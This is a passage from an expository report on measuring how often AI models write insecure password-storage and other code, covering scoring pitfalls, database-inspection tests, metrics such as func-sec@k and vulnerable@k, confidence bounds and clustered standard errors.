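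Singh also checked for an explicit work factor, and again 18 of the 20 applications failed. This check is easier to justify, because a library's default can be too low. The freelancer whose bcrypt code ran only 64 iterations had used PgCrypto, a PostgreSQL database extension that defaults to 64. But when a program doesn't state a work factor, the scorer should look up the library's default rather than fail the program automatically.

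Rashidi's text patterns probably make the same error on a smaller scale. All three password samples in which the script found no salt named a password hashing function. A Go sample that Rashidi prints calls bcrypt, and the printed lines never mention a salt because the library adds it. A JavaScript sample has a variable called `saltRounds`, which holds the work factor. If the pattern only looks for the word "salt", it would match this sample for the wrong reason.

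These errors can also occur in Rashidi's overall score, which is the share of secure patterns present minus the share of insecure ones. The password task has three secure patterns (a password hashing function, a salt and a constant-time comparison) and one insecure pattern, a weak hash. A safe bcrypt program with no explicit salt in its code scores 2/3 − 0 = 0.67. In JavaScript and Go, the weak-hash pattern covers MD5 and SHA-1 but not SHA-256, so one round of salted SHA-256 with a constant-time comparison would also score 0.67.

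People also make this mistake when grading by hand. Patnaik and colleagues gave ChatGPT's bcrypt code points for hashing, salting and a long enough salt, but none for the hash length or the iterations, which bcrypt supplies automatically. Yardim and colleagues list one freelancer's Spring Security bcrypt code as unsalted and give it a score of 4, although Spring's encoder always generates a salt. The freelancer may have bypassed the encoder and supplied a fixed salt, but the results don't show why the code lost points.

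Checking for explicit salt code can also miss real flaws. A simple search would pass a program that uses the same fixed salt for every user, because the program contains salt code.

### Text patterns, scanners, reviewers and attacks

Matching text patterns takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but a program can call bcrypt and still store the hash badly, as Rashidi warns. Static analysers such as GitHub's CodeQL go further by tracing data through a program and checking what they find against a library of rules. They miss insecure code that no rule covers.

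An early benchmark called SecurityEval shows how much scanners can miss. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that its creators found the targeted weakness in 18% of GitHub Copilot's code samples when they used CodeQL, and in 74% when they read the code themselves. These figures are out of date, since both CodeQL's rules and the models have changed, and they cover many kinds of weakness. But any insecure rate based only on a scanner needs a similar check by hand. The detector in CyberSecEval, another early benchmark, found 79% of the flaws that people had labelled.

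False alarms matter more as models improve. If a share *p* of samples is insecure, and a detector flags a share *r* of those and a share *f* of the safe ones, it flags *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f* of all samples. With *r* at CyberSecEval's 79% and *f* assumed to be 5%, the detector flags 42% of samples when half are insecure, which is somewhat too low. When only 1% are insecure, it flags 5.7%, nearly six times too many, and 86% of its warnings are false. Current models' password code rarely has glaring flaws, so an evaluator should check every flagged sample by hand, as well as some of those that passed.

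Manual review handles unusual code better, but reviewers need rules for scoring what libraries do automatically, and they don't always grade consistently. Yardim and colleagues list three freelancers' programs with the same description, one round of SHA-256 and a 128-bit salt, but the programs scored 5, 4 and 3. A non-random salt would explain one lost point, but the published columns do not explain the second. Two reviewers who grade the same programs separately can at least measure how often they disagree.

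A model can also act as the reviewer. It is much faster than a person and can follow code that no preset pattern covers, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it is judging. That was a risk in Morkonda and colleagues' study, where GPT-4o judged some of its own code. Sun and colleagues' agents found most of the flaws in code they had just written, but the test didn't measure how often they would have criticised safe code. Anyone who uses a model as a judge should first measure how often it misses flaws and how often it criticises safe code, using programs that people have already graded, including some with automatic salts.

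A successful attack on the running program is the most convincing evidence of a flaw, because it proves that the flaw can be exploited. But a failed attack proves much less, especially for password storage, since most attacks don't test how the passwords are stored.

### Looking in the database

A tester can't detect weak password storage by using the application, because registration and login work normally whether the program uses bcrypt, MD5 or plain text. Injection flaws can be detected this way: the tester types a malicious string into a form, and the application returns data that it should have kept private.

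None of Singh's attacks on the running applications could detect a weak hash, so the results on password storage come entirely from reading the code. Response times give a slight clue, because bcrypt takes noticeably longer than MD5, but a slow server could produce the same delay.

A test can get around this by looking at what the application has stored. *BaxBench* runs each program in an isolated container, lets it keep its data in an SQLite database, and searches the files for passwords and unencrypted secrets after the attacks, which catches flaws that the attacks miss. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes a system that automatically writes security tests for the same tasks. In six scenarios, it found exploits that the human experts had missed. But when one of its creators compared the two sets of tests, the flaws that only BaxBench's tests caught came most often from poorly protected credentials.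 BaxBench finds plain-text passwords in those cases by inspecting the database.

Because the test supplies the passwords, it can check for much more than plain-text storage. It registers two accounts with the same long, unusual password, then repeats the registrations in a second, fresh installation of the application.

| What the test finds | What it means |
|---|---|
| The password itself or its Base64 form | Plain text or encoding |
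| The MD5, SHA-1 or SHA-256 hash of the password | A fast hash with no salt |
| The same stored value for both accounts | No salt, or one constant salt |
| The same value for the same username in both copies | No salt, a constant salt, or one built from the username |
| A label such as `$2b$10$` | The function and its work factor (here bcrypt with an exponent of 10) |

The test in the last row works because most password libraries store the function's name and settings with the hash. NIST recommends this so that sites can move to stronger settings later. The test can also run the named function on the known password, with the stored salt, and check that it gets the same hash. The test doesn't depend on whether the source code mentions a salt, so bcrypt, Argon2 and Werkzeug's helper no longer cause false alarms.

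Some flaws still require reading the code. Encrypted passwords can look much like unlabelled hashes, appearing as random bytes that differ for each account. Code that calls PBKDF2 directly often stores no label, so the test can't tell how many iterations the code used. A salted fast hash also has no standard label, though the test can try the common ways of combining the salt and the password. The search should also include log files, since a program can hash a password correctly in the database and write it to a log in plain text.

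A tester can detect one storage flaw from the login page. If bcrypt has truncated a 100-byte password, the first 72 bytes are enough to log in.

### Code that works and code that is secure

Any test that only looks for flaws would pass a registration function that does nothing, because such a function contains no plain text, no MD5 and no constant salt. In Yardim and colleagues' laboratory study, none of the five students without instructions managed to store any user data, so a scanner would have found no plain-text passwords in their databases.

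The opposite happened in the first Bonn study, where one of the four students who scored 6 had called Spring's encoder correctly, but his program did not store the user's data. The score measures only the code's security, so whether the program works has to be reported alongside it as a separate result.

Both tests, for function and security, must run on the same program, because separate pass rates aren't enough to work out how many programs pass both. If 80% of a model's samples work and, in a separate experiment, 80% are secure, the share that is both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

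CWEval, the benchmark that Santos de Moura and colleagues used to compare 32 models, has two tests for each short function. One checks whether the function works, and the other runs it on an attack input. Each task also has two reference solutions, one that passes only the functional test and one that passes both. These show that a secure solution is possible and that the security test can tell the two apart. A password benchmark could use a larger set of references in the same way: plain text, salted SHA-256, bcrypt with an automatic salt, and PBKDF2 with slightly fewer iterations than the chosen minimum. A checker that doesn't recognize bcrypt's automatic salt would fail the bcrypt reference, so the evaluator would find the problem before testing any models.

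The functional test also must not fail a program for being secure. NIST requires at least 15 characters when a password is the only login factor, so a test that registers with an eight-character password would count a compliant program as broken.

Even with joint testing, the choice of denominator can change the result. Farinha ran BaxBench's 28 back ends in several ways, including these two.

| Result | Direct request, FastAPI, no security reminder | Coding agent, Flask, with security requirements |
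|---|---|---|
| Works | 26 | 19 |
| Works and resists the attacks | 17 | 16 |
| Secure share of working programs | 65% | 84% |
| Security tests did not all finish | 5 | 10 |

The second run looks much better if only working programs count, but it produced one fewer program that both worked and was secure. An evaluator should therefore publish the total number of programs, the number that work, and the number that also pass the security tests. Because the two runs used different frameworks and set-ups, comparing them does not show what effect the requirements had.

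How the last row is scored also affects the insecure share. Farinha gives that share as 17% in the second run, or 3 of the 18 programs whose security tests all finished. Counting the ten programs with unfinished tests would put the share of all 28 between 11%, if all ten were secure, and 46%, if none were.

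## What changes when a model is sampled many times?

The 20 students in the first Bonn study each wrote one program, so their results are an estimate of how many students get password storage wrong. Twenty samples from one model for the same prompt are an estimate of how often that model gets it wrong on that prompt. Researchers who added 80 students would have learned more about students in general, but an evaluator who draws 80 more samples learns more about this model's answers to this prompt and nothing about other models or prompts.

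An error rate also means something different for a group of developers than for a model. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) describes a study in which developers could write password storage in any language, including pseudocode. About 52 of them hashed the passwords, of whom 26 chose an unsuitable method and 11 a secure modern one. Like the figures from Bonn, these do not show how often any one developer would choose badly. But if a model writes insecure code for a prompt half the time, everyone who sends it that prompt has the same 50% chance of getting insecure code.

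Evaluators can also restart a model from the same point as often as they like, whereas a developer who repeats a task remembers the first attempt. This lets evaluators measure the best or worst of ten attempts by the same model, which was not possible with developers in the Bonn studies.

### Measures for one sample and for many

The usual score for generated code is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* samples passes the functional tests. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter version, func-sec@k, which requires one sample to pass both the functional and the security tests. *SALLM* (Siddiq, Devareddy and Santos, 2024) introduced two measures of security alone, vulnerable@k and secure@k.

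| Measure | What it gives | As *k* grows |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure rate | Share of samples that fail the security test | Does not depend on *k* |
| pass@k, or func@k | Chance that at least one of *k* samples works | Rises |
| func-sec@k | Chance that at least one of *k* samples works and is secure | Rises |
| vulnerable@k | Chance that at least one of *k* samples is insecure | Rises |
| secure@k | Chance that all *k* samples are free of detected flaws | Falls |

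The names func-sec@k and secure@k are easy to confuse. A high func-sec@10 means that ten attempts usually include at least one that is both functional and secure, while a high secure@10 means that all ten are usually secure. When *k* is 1, vulnerable@k is the insecure rate.

Siddiq and colleagues drew ten samples for each of 100 Python prompts from five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The results are now dated, but they show how vulnerable@k can make a weak model look safe. StarCoder, an open-weight model, had the lowest average vulnerable@k of the five, but it also produced working code least often, with a pass@1 of 8% at a temperature of 0.2. A broken program often has no flaw for a test to find.

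A sample can also count as neither vulnerable nor secure. For GPT-4 at temperature zero, static analysis gave a vulnerable@5 of 48% and a secure@5 of 52%, which add up to 100%. When Siddiq and colleagues ran the programs against security tests instead, the figures were 53% and 17%. The remaining 30% are probably programs that did not run properly.

### Ten samples out of a hundred

An evaluator could measure vulnerable@10 directly by drawing ten samples, checking whether any is insecure, and repeating this many times. A method that needs fewer samples is to draw *n* samples once, count the *v* insecure ones, and calculate how often *k* samples picked at random from those *n* (here, *k* = 10) would include at least one insecure sample.

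Let C(*n*, *k*) be the number of ways to pick *k* samples out of *n*. Only *n* − *v* of the samples are secure, so C(*n* − *v*, *k*) of the possible picks contain no insecure sample. The chance of picking no insecure sample is therefore C(*n* − *v*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), and the chance of picking at least one is

vulnerable@k = 1 − C(*n* − *v*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*).

If 5 of 100 samples are insecure and *k* is 10, the first pick is secure with probability 95/100. The second is secure with probability 94/99 if the first was, and so on down to 86/91 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives 0.584, so the chance of at least one insecure sample is about 0.42. Replacing *v* with 95, the number of secure samples, gives the chance of at least one secure sample. C(5, 10) is zero because ten samples can't be picked from five, so that chance is 1.

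If all 100 samples work, func-sec@k is also the chance of at least one secure sample, and the same batch gives these results:

| *k* | At least one insecure (vulnerable@k) | None insecure (secure@k) | At least one secure (func-sec@k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 23% | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 42% | 58% | 100% |
| 50 | 97% | 3% | 100% |

A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − *v*/*n*)ᵏ, gives 0.40 instead of 0.42 for ten samples. It treats the measured 5% as the model's exact rate, and its result is too low on average. The error is larger in small tests. With one insecure sample in ten and *k* = 5, the simpler formula gives 0.41 and the formula with C gives 0.50. The latter has no such bias because any *k* of the *n* samples are equivalent to *k* new samples from the model, and it averages over all such sets. The formula with C cannot be used when *k* is larger than *n*, so ten samples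 are not enough to estimate vulnerable@50.

Benchmarks calculate these values for each prompt and then average them, so two models with the same insecure rate can score differently. On a test with 20 prompts, model A might write insecure code 5% of the time on every prompt, while model B always does so on one prompt and never on the other 19. Both have an insecure rate of 5%, but vulnerable@10 is 40% for A and 5% for B. Someone who can recognise secure code will almost always find some among ten of A's samples, but will never find any among B's samples for the prompt it fails.

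Real models often behave like B. In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues tested 12 models on CWEval with ten samples per task. Their chart covers each model on 12 types of weakness. In 44 of the 144 combinations of model and weakness, every working function was insecure.

Temperature also affects the results. At temperature zero, GPT-3.5 passed Siddiq and colleagues' functional tests 42% of the time, whether it had one attempt or five, because it kept producing the same answers. At temperature 1, its pass@1 fell to 35.8%, but its pass@5 rose to 54.8%. The higher setting therefore helps a tool that can test five answers, but hurts a developer who takes the first. An evaluator should use the temperature of the product under test, or at least report the one used.

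### One developer, a selecting tool and a whole company

A developer who accepts the first working answer needs to know what share of working programs are insecure. The results at *k* = 10 or *k* = 50 do not apply, because the developer does not generate the other samples.

func-sec@k suits a tool that writes several programs and keeps the best, provided that the tool can tell which one is secure. An ordinary functional test cannot do this for password storage, so a tool that keeps the first program to pass will keep an insecure one as often as before.

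An imperfect security check reduces the share of insecure programs but does not eliminate them. Suppose that 5% of samples are insecure and a scanner catches 79% of those, as CyberSecEval's detector did, while wrongly rejecting 5% of the secure ones. About 1.2% of the programs it accepts will still be insecure. Generating 50 candidates instead of ten does not lower that share, because the extra candidates contain undetected flaws at the same rate.

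A company whose developers request login code many times has to worry about the bad samples as well as the typical one. If 200 developers each accept one answer and the insecure rate is 5%, the company can expect about ten insecure programs, possibly with the same flaw. Vulnerable@200, the probability that at least one of the 200 programs is insecure, is then almost exactly 1. The expected number is more useful here because it indicates whether the company is likely to have closer to two insecure programs or fifty. Vulnerable@k is more informative when failures are rare. With an insecure rate of 0.1%, for example, Vulnerable@200 is 18%.

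### CIPHER's case for the plain insecure rate

In *CIPHER*, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that pass@k is the wrong kind of measure for cryptographic code. It assumes that one correct solution is enough, because a developer can pick the one that works. They say an attacker needs only one vulnerability, and a hard-coded key remains exploitable however many clean samples the model could have written. They therefore report the share of outputs with at least one vulnerability.

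Their choice of measure is right for code that nobody reviews, but the reason they give is slightly off. An attacker can exploit only the program that someone deploys, not the discarded samples. Generating more samples therefore helps security only if someone can tell the secure ones from the insecure ones. Manolov and colleagues also note that developers cannot reliably do this without expert review. When a test can do it, choosing among several samples works for security just as it does for functionality. For example, a tester can detect unsalted MD5 by looking in the database.

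CIPHER has 150 cryptographic tasks in Python, including password storage, key management and certificate checks. Each task has three prompts. The insecure prompt contains bad advice, such as turning off certificate checks for compatibility, the neutral prompt asks for "production-ready" code, and the secure prompt asks for good practice and forbids known mistakes. Manolov and colleagues drew five samples per prompt from each of seven models, or 2,250 per model. The table gives the share of vulnerable outputs for five of the models and the pooled figure for all seven.

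| Model | Insecure prompt | Neutral prompt | Secure prompt | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9% | 90.2% | 88.2% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.5% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 65.3% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 68.8% | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 62.9% | 53.7% | 51.3% | 56.0% |
| All seven models | 76.9% | 74.2% | 71.7% | |

These rates are far higher than those in the recent password tests, partly because CIPHER's definition of a vulnerability is so broad. One of its 58 labels covers keeping a plain-text password in memory longer than necessary. Python programs can't reliably erase a string, so a strict judge could apply that label to most login code. Another label covers hard-coding a signature algorithm in a way that prevents replacing it later, whereas CWEval's test for login tokens fails functions that don't fix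 the algorithm.

The ranking is also doubtful. CIPHER does not run the code, so a short or broken program can score well, and the best result came from a small model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4o judged all of the nearly 16,000 outputs, and a manual audit of 210 found its judgments 86% accurate. In the audit, GPT-4o missed flaws about as often as it reported flaws that weren't there, so the totals may be roughly right by CIPHER's own definitions. But the audit was too small to show whether GPT-4o's errors favored some models over others.

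The comparison between prompts is more reliable because the definitions and the judge stay the same. The secure prompt lowered the pooled rate by only 2.5 percentage points. According to Manolov and colleagues, it often removed the flaw it named and left others in place. An insecure rate that counts all flaws can hide such a change, so an evaluator testing an instruction about passwords should also report the rate for password flaws alone.

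### How little zero failures prove

Current models rarely store passwords in plain text, so many tests will find no failures. Such a result puts an upper bound on the true insecure rate, *p*. The chance of *n* secure samples in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For five samples the bound is 45%, meaning that a model that writes insecure code 45% of the time would still pass the test one time in 20.

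| Samples, all secure | 95% upper bound on the insecure rate | Chance of catching a 5% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 23% |
| 15 | 18% | 54% |
| 41 | 7% | 88% |
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | almost 100% |

For more than about 20 samples, the bound is close to 3 divided by *n*. The intervals given earlier for the Bonn groups are slightly wider because they allow for error in both directions. For 0 failures in 20, the two-sided interval reaches 17%, compared with 14% for the one-sided bound.

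Even if all five ChatGPT answers that Patnaik and colleagues collected had been secure, ChatGPT's underlying rate of insecure answers could still have been 45%. A single secure application, as in Singh's tests, rules out almost no failure rate, since an assistant that fails 95% of the time would still produce a secure application once in 20 attempts on average.

Larger totals can be misleading when they combine several models. Rashidi's script found no weak hash in 41 samples, which gives an upper bound of 7% on the failure rate for that mixture of nine open-weight models. Each model contributed fewer than five samples on average, so the bound for a typical model is about as loose as the one from Patnaik and colleagues' test. Claude Code's six successes in Ong and Vikati's test are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39%.

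Repeated failures prove more than repeated successes. Codex set fewer PBKDF2 iterations than OWASP recommends in all three of its Python sessions. If it made this mistake in less than 37% of sessions, all three sessions in a test would contain it less than 5% of the time. Three sessions are therefore enough to show that the low setting was not rare, at least for that prompt and version.

All these bounds assume independent samples and a security test that catches every flaw, and they apply only to the prompts tested. Comparing two models that rarely write insecure code takes even more samples. If one writes insecure code in 1% of samples and the other in 3%, an evaluator needs roughly 800 samples from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

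### Newer models and the remaining gap

Santos de Moura and colleagues had enough samples to compare models at both ends of the scale. They collected 100 programs from each of 32 models for each of CWEval's 119 tasks, or 380,800 in all, reusing samples from CWEval's creators for four older models. The models come from seven families and include three successive versions of each family's flagship and, in some families, a smaller and cheaper model. The prompts did not ask for security.

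Their main result is the gap between func@k and func-sec@k. At *k* = 1, the gap is the share of samples that work but are insecure. Among the newest flagships, it ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At *k* = 50, the gap is the share of tasks for which 50 attempts include a working program but none that is also secure. It was smaller than at *k* = 1 in every model family, so these models can often write a secure version of a function when their first attempt is insecure.

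The next table shows, in percentage points, how the gap changed from the first flagship in each of five families. A negative number means the gap narrowed, and an asterisk marks a change that could easily be due to chance.

| Family | Middle version, *k* = 1 | Middle version, *k* = 50 | Newest version, *k* = 1 | Newest version, *k* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −20.5 | −18.1 | −17.5 | −14.8 |
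| DeepSeek | −1.1* | −11.4 | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| Google | −6.5 | −11.4 | −2.7* | −10.7 |
| Z.ai | −1.4* | +4.2 | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Qwen | +0.5* | +7.4 | −5.0 | −3.3* |

Qwen's middle version is a real example of the difference between models A and B. Its gap grew by 7.4 points at *k* = 50 but hardly changed at *k* = 1, so a test with one sample per task would have missed the change. Santos de Moura and colleagues suggest that the model lost the ability to write secure code for some tasks altogether, while its single attempts stayed about as secure on average.

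The gap can also understate progress. Google's func@1 rose from 0.69 to 0.94 between its first and newest flagships. The gap at *k* = 1 fell only from about 0.31 to 0.28, because far more of the programs now work, including insecure ones. But the insecure share of working programs fell from roughly 44% to 30%, so a developer who uses whatever works is noticeably safer with the newer model.

Every flagship line became more secure in absolute terms over all three versions, though single upgrades sometimes made a model less secure. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's newest small model, was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weakness types that Santos de Moura and colleagues examined closely. The cheaper model in a family was not always the riskier one. In 13 of 22 comparisons between a flagship and a smaller model from the same family, the gaps did not differ significantly,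 and the smaller model did worse in eight of the other nine.

Some weaknesses hardly improved. Nearly every model wrote user input into log files without removing line breaks, so an attacker could forge log entries. In a login system, these could be false records of successful or failed logins.

We can learn little about password storage from these results. The only credential weakness that Santos de Moura and colleagues discuss is improper checking of token signatures (CWE-347). All the proprietary model lines improved on it, and no open-weight line improved to a similar degree. The paper concentrates on the 16 weakness types with the highest insecure rates, so a password task that most models passed would not appear in that part of the analysis. Several of the types are also tested with only one or two tasks. Sampling each task a hundred times gives a precise measure of how a model performs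 on that task, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a differently worded request about the same weakness.

Cannavale and colleagues had reached a gloomier conclusion from four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. They describe the proprietary models' progress as marginal, a narrowing of about 5 points, but their results show that this was only the first step. By the last version, the gap at *k* = 10 had narrowed by 21.6 points for GPT and 12.9 for Claude. Only Llama showed no clear improvement. The best model, GPT-5.2, reached a func-sec@10 of 81.5%, which applies only if the user can pick the secure program out of ten.

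Laboratories could publish such measurements with each new model. Cannavale and colleagues found that OpenAI presented GPT-5.2's coding ability mainly through benchmarks of whether code works. Meta's model card for Llama 4 described testing against misuse for cyberattacks, but it emphasised general capability over any systematic measurement of secure coding. Both releases date from 2025, so they don't show what laboratories' 2026 system cards (their published reports on testing new models) contain. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend publishing func-sec@k and the gap beside the usual scores, with a comparison to the previous version for each type of weakness. Laboratories need to choose *k* in advance. Google, for example, could report a significant improvement since its first flagship at *k* = 50 but not at *k* = 1.

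### When an agent tests and revises its own work

A coding agent may write several drafts, run tests and change its code before it finishes, so one sample is the whole run, from the initial files and prompt to the final code. A run counts as one secure sample if the agent starts with MD5 but replaces it with bcrypt before finishing, and as one insecure sample if it removes working bcrypt code, as one student did in the 2018 study. The Bonn researchers scored the students' code the same way.

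Recent agent benchmarks count each attempt at a task as one sample, however many commands the agent runs. *CWE-bench* (2026) asks agents to audit software projects and repair the weaknesses they find. Eleven agents attempted each of 100 public tasks four times, which makes 4,400 samples. *CWE-bench* publishes the final patch, the cost and a record of the agent's steps for every run, so other researchers can check both the score and how the agent reached it.

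Agent runs are expensive, so evaluators want to know how few they need. *PRECEPT* (2026), which tests written security principles for coding agents, compares ten runs per task with twenty. On CWEval, every agent's share of working and secure programs changed by no more than one percentage point, and the standard errors were at most 5% larger with ten runs. This is probably because results vary much more between tasks than between runs of the same task, so extra runs do little to make the benchmark average more precise.

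Ten runs are still too few to rule out a rare failure on a single prompt. If all ten are secure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%, and twenty secure runs lower it to 14%. Evaluators should therefore spend money on more tasks if they want a benchmark average, and on more runs of the same prompt if they want to know whether an agent ever stores passwords in plain text.

Each run needs a fresh copy of the project and a new conversation. Otherwise the agent may copy code from an earlier run, including any flaws. Runs that crash or exceed the time limit belong in the total, because leaving them out would favour an agent that fails on the hardest tasks. If the tester asks the agent to review its code, as in Singh's self-review, the reviewed program belongs to a different test condition and is not a second sample of the original one.

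Some products start several agents at once and return only the best result. That result counts as one sample because it is all the user receives, but its score reflects a choice among several attempts. Comparing it with a single run of another model can make the product look better merely because it used more computation. Reports should therefore list the number of internal attempts and the cost per run beside the insecure rate. Internal testing removes only the flaws that the tests can detect, and an ordinary login test does not detect MD5.

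## Do repeated samples count as separate authors?

A thousand samples from one model for one prompt differ only in the random draws that produced them, whereas a thousand developers who each write one login system differ in their training, their habits and the web pages they rely on. The samples are enough to estimate how often the model's answers to that prompt are insecure, to within about three percentage points, but they are a poor guide to the model's code in general.

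### Where the variation comes from

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation in coding results comes from repeated runs and how much from the problems. They tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from the practice site LeetCode, running each of two prompt versions five times. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so running a problem again mostly repeated the first result.

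Statisticians express this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of total variance that lies between prompts. If ρ is 0, every prompt has the same insecure rate, as with the imaginary model A, which wrote insecure code 5% of the time whatever the prompt. If ρ is 1, each prompt produces either only secure code or only insecure code, as with model B. ρ would be 0.5 if half the prompts had an insecure rate of about 15% and the other half about 85%.

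For the 14 models with comparable settings, Zhou and colleagues found correlations from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. They used a low temperature of 0.3, which probably made repeated runs more alike. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.30 to 0.77 for agents on general assistant tasks. A value of 0.5 is plausible for password code, but neither study graded security and nobody has measured it.

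Models also differ from one another, and taking more samples from one model cannot measure that variation. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that the spread among one model's answers to one prompt made up only 11–34% of the total variance. The task was to think of new uses for plastic bottles, so the share for code could be quite different.

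### What 1,000 samples are worth

Suppose an evaluator draws 100 samples for each of 10 prompts and wants to know how often the model writes insecure code in general. Each sample is correlated with the 99 others from its prompt, which makes the average less certain than 1,000 independent samples would. With *m* samples per prompt, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

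design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With *m* = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The 1,000 samples therefore carry about as much information as 1,000/50.5 ≈ 20 independent samples, one from each of 20 different prompts.

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Total samples | Equivalent independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
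| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With 10 prompts, the effective sample size cannot exceed 10/ρ = 20, however many samples the evaluator draws. Extra samples make the estimated rate for each prompt more precise, but they don't show whether those 10 prompts are typical. On the LeetCode problems, Zhou and colleagues calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most.

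New prompts cost more than new samples because each one has to be written and given a reliable security test. Zhou and colleagues calculate the best number of samples per prompt as √[(variance within prompts ÷ variance between prompts) × (cost of a prompt ÷ cost of a sample)]. At ρ = 0.5 the two variances are equal, so if a prompt costs as much as 25 samples, the best number is five. The budget for 10 prompts with 100 samples each, which are worth about 20 independent samples, would then cover 41 prompts with five samples each, which are worth about 68.

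The prompts also have to set different tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems with three styles of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Programs failed on much the same test inputs whether or not they came from the same style of prompt. Twenty rewordings of one registration task should therefore count as one cluster of related results unless the data show otherwise.

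### How to calculate the error

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a standard error that accounts for such clusters. Each sample scores 1 if it is insecure and 0 if it is secure, and its deviation is that score minus the overall average. The clustered standard error is calculated by adding up the deviations within each prompt, squaring each prompt's total, adding the squares, taking the square root, and dividing by the total number of samples.

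If every prompt has the same number of samples, there is a shortcut with almost the same result. Calculate each prompt's insecure rate, take the standard deviation of those rates and divide it by the square root of the number of prompts. For example, 10 prompts with 100 samples each might have these insecure rates:

0%, 0%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 80%, 90%

The average is 30% and the standard deviation is 32.7 points, so the standard error is 32.7/√10 ≈ 10.3 points. Treating the 1,000 samples as independent would give 1.4 points. That mistake produces a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 33%, whereas the correct one runs from about 7% to 53%. (With only 10 prompts, the multiplier for the interval is 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96.)

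The wide interval applies to new prompts of the same kind. Someone who cares only about these 10, perhaps because they are a company's standard templates, can leave out the variation between prompts, which lowers the standard error to about 1.1 points. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling all the runs gave an interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed list.

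The mistake is easy to make. When Miller reanalysed a maths test that asks each of 250 questions in several languages, the clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one, and on a reading test it was three times as large. Using clustered intervals, Zhou and colleagues could not tell apart 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on their leaderboard. To compare two models, Miller recommends giving both the same prompts and analysing the difference on each prompt, which removes much of the variation caused by some tasks being harder than others. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for analysing evaluations, supports clustered standard errors for repeated samples.

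Clustering by prompt supports conclusions only about the model tested. A claim about AI models in general requires clustering by model, and even different models are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models often give the same wrong answer, and that accurate models do so more often than weak ones.

### Flaws that recur across applications

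Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) looked for recurring flaws in 1,050 web applications that six models generated. They ran the scanners CodeQL and Semgrep on the code and linked each finding to a feature of the application, such as login or file upload. They listed every distinct combination of feature and finding and calculated the share that appeared more than once. The table gives the results for CodeQL.

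| Model | In more than one wording of a task | In more than one application of the same type | Also in another type of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 34% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | 32% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25% | 41% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30% | 36% | 53% |
| Composer | 36% | 46% | 57% |
| Grok | 12% | 28% | 57% |

The types were online shops, internal tools, social media, blogs and dashboards. For every model, the figure for transfer to another type is higher than the one for recurrence within a type. Kordonsky and colleagues conclude that many of the flaws are tendencies of the model and do not depend on the kind of application. The transfer figures show that flaws cross between types, but the comparison exaggerates how easily they do. A finding from an online shop could reappear in any of four other types, but it recurred within its type only if a second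 online shop had the same finding.

Each task had five wordings, and 64–88% of the combinations appeared under only one of them, which is less repetition than one might expect from a model with fixed habits. Each model wrote one program per wording, so the data can't show whether a flaw disappeared because of the new wording or because of random variation between samples. A second sample for each wording would have separated the two.

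Among the features closest to password storage, account registration had the highest recurrence. It was 100% for four of the six models, meaning that every kind of finding in their registration code appeared in at least two programs, though not necessarily in every program. Features typically had only about three kinds of finding, so 100% may rest on just one or two. Most of the recurring registration findings were missing request limits or a debugging mode left on, and none was weak password hashing.

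These are scanner findings, and nobody has shown that attackers could exploit them all. A manual check confirmed that 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of Semgrep's were insecure patterns. False alarms can recur too, because a scanner that wrongly flags a harmless piece of code will flag it in every program where the model repeats it.

In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models each write three C++ solutions to each of 851 competitive programming tasks. They ran the programs with sanitizers, tools that report memory errors and similar faults as they happen. The table shows the share of programs with at least one such fault in each of a model's three sets of solutions.

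| Model | Lowest of three sets | Highest of three sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 8.2% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5% | 10.3% |
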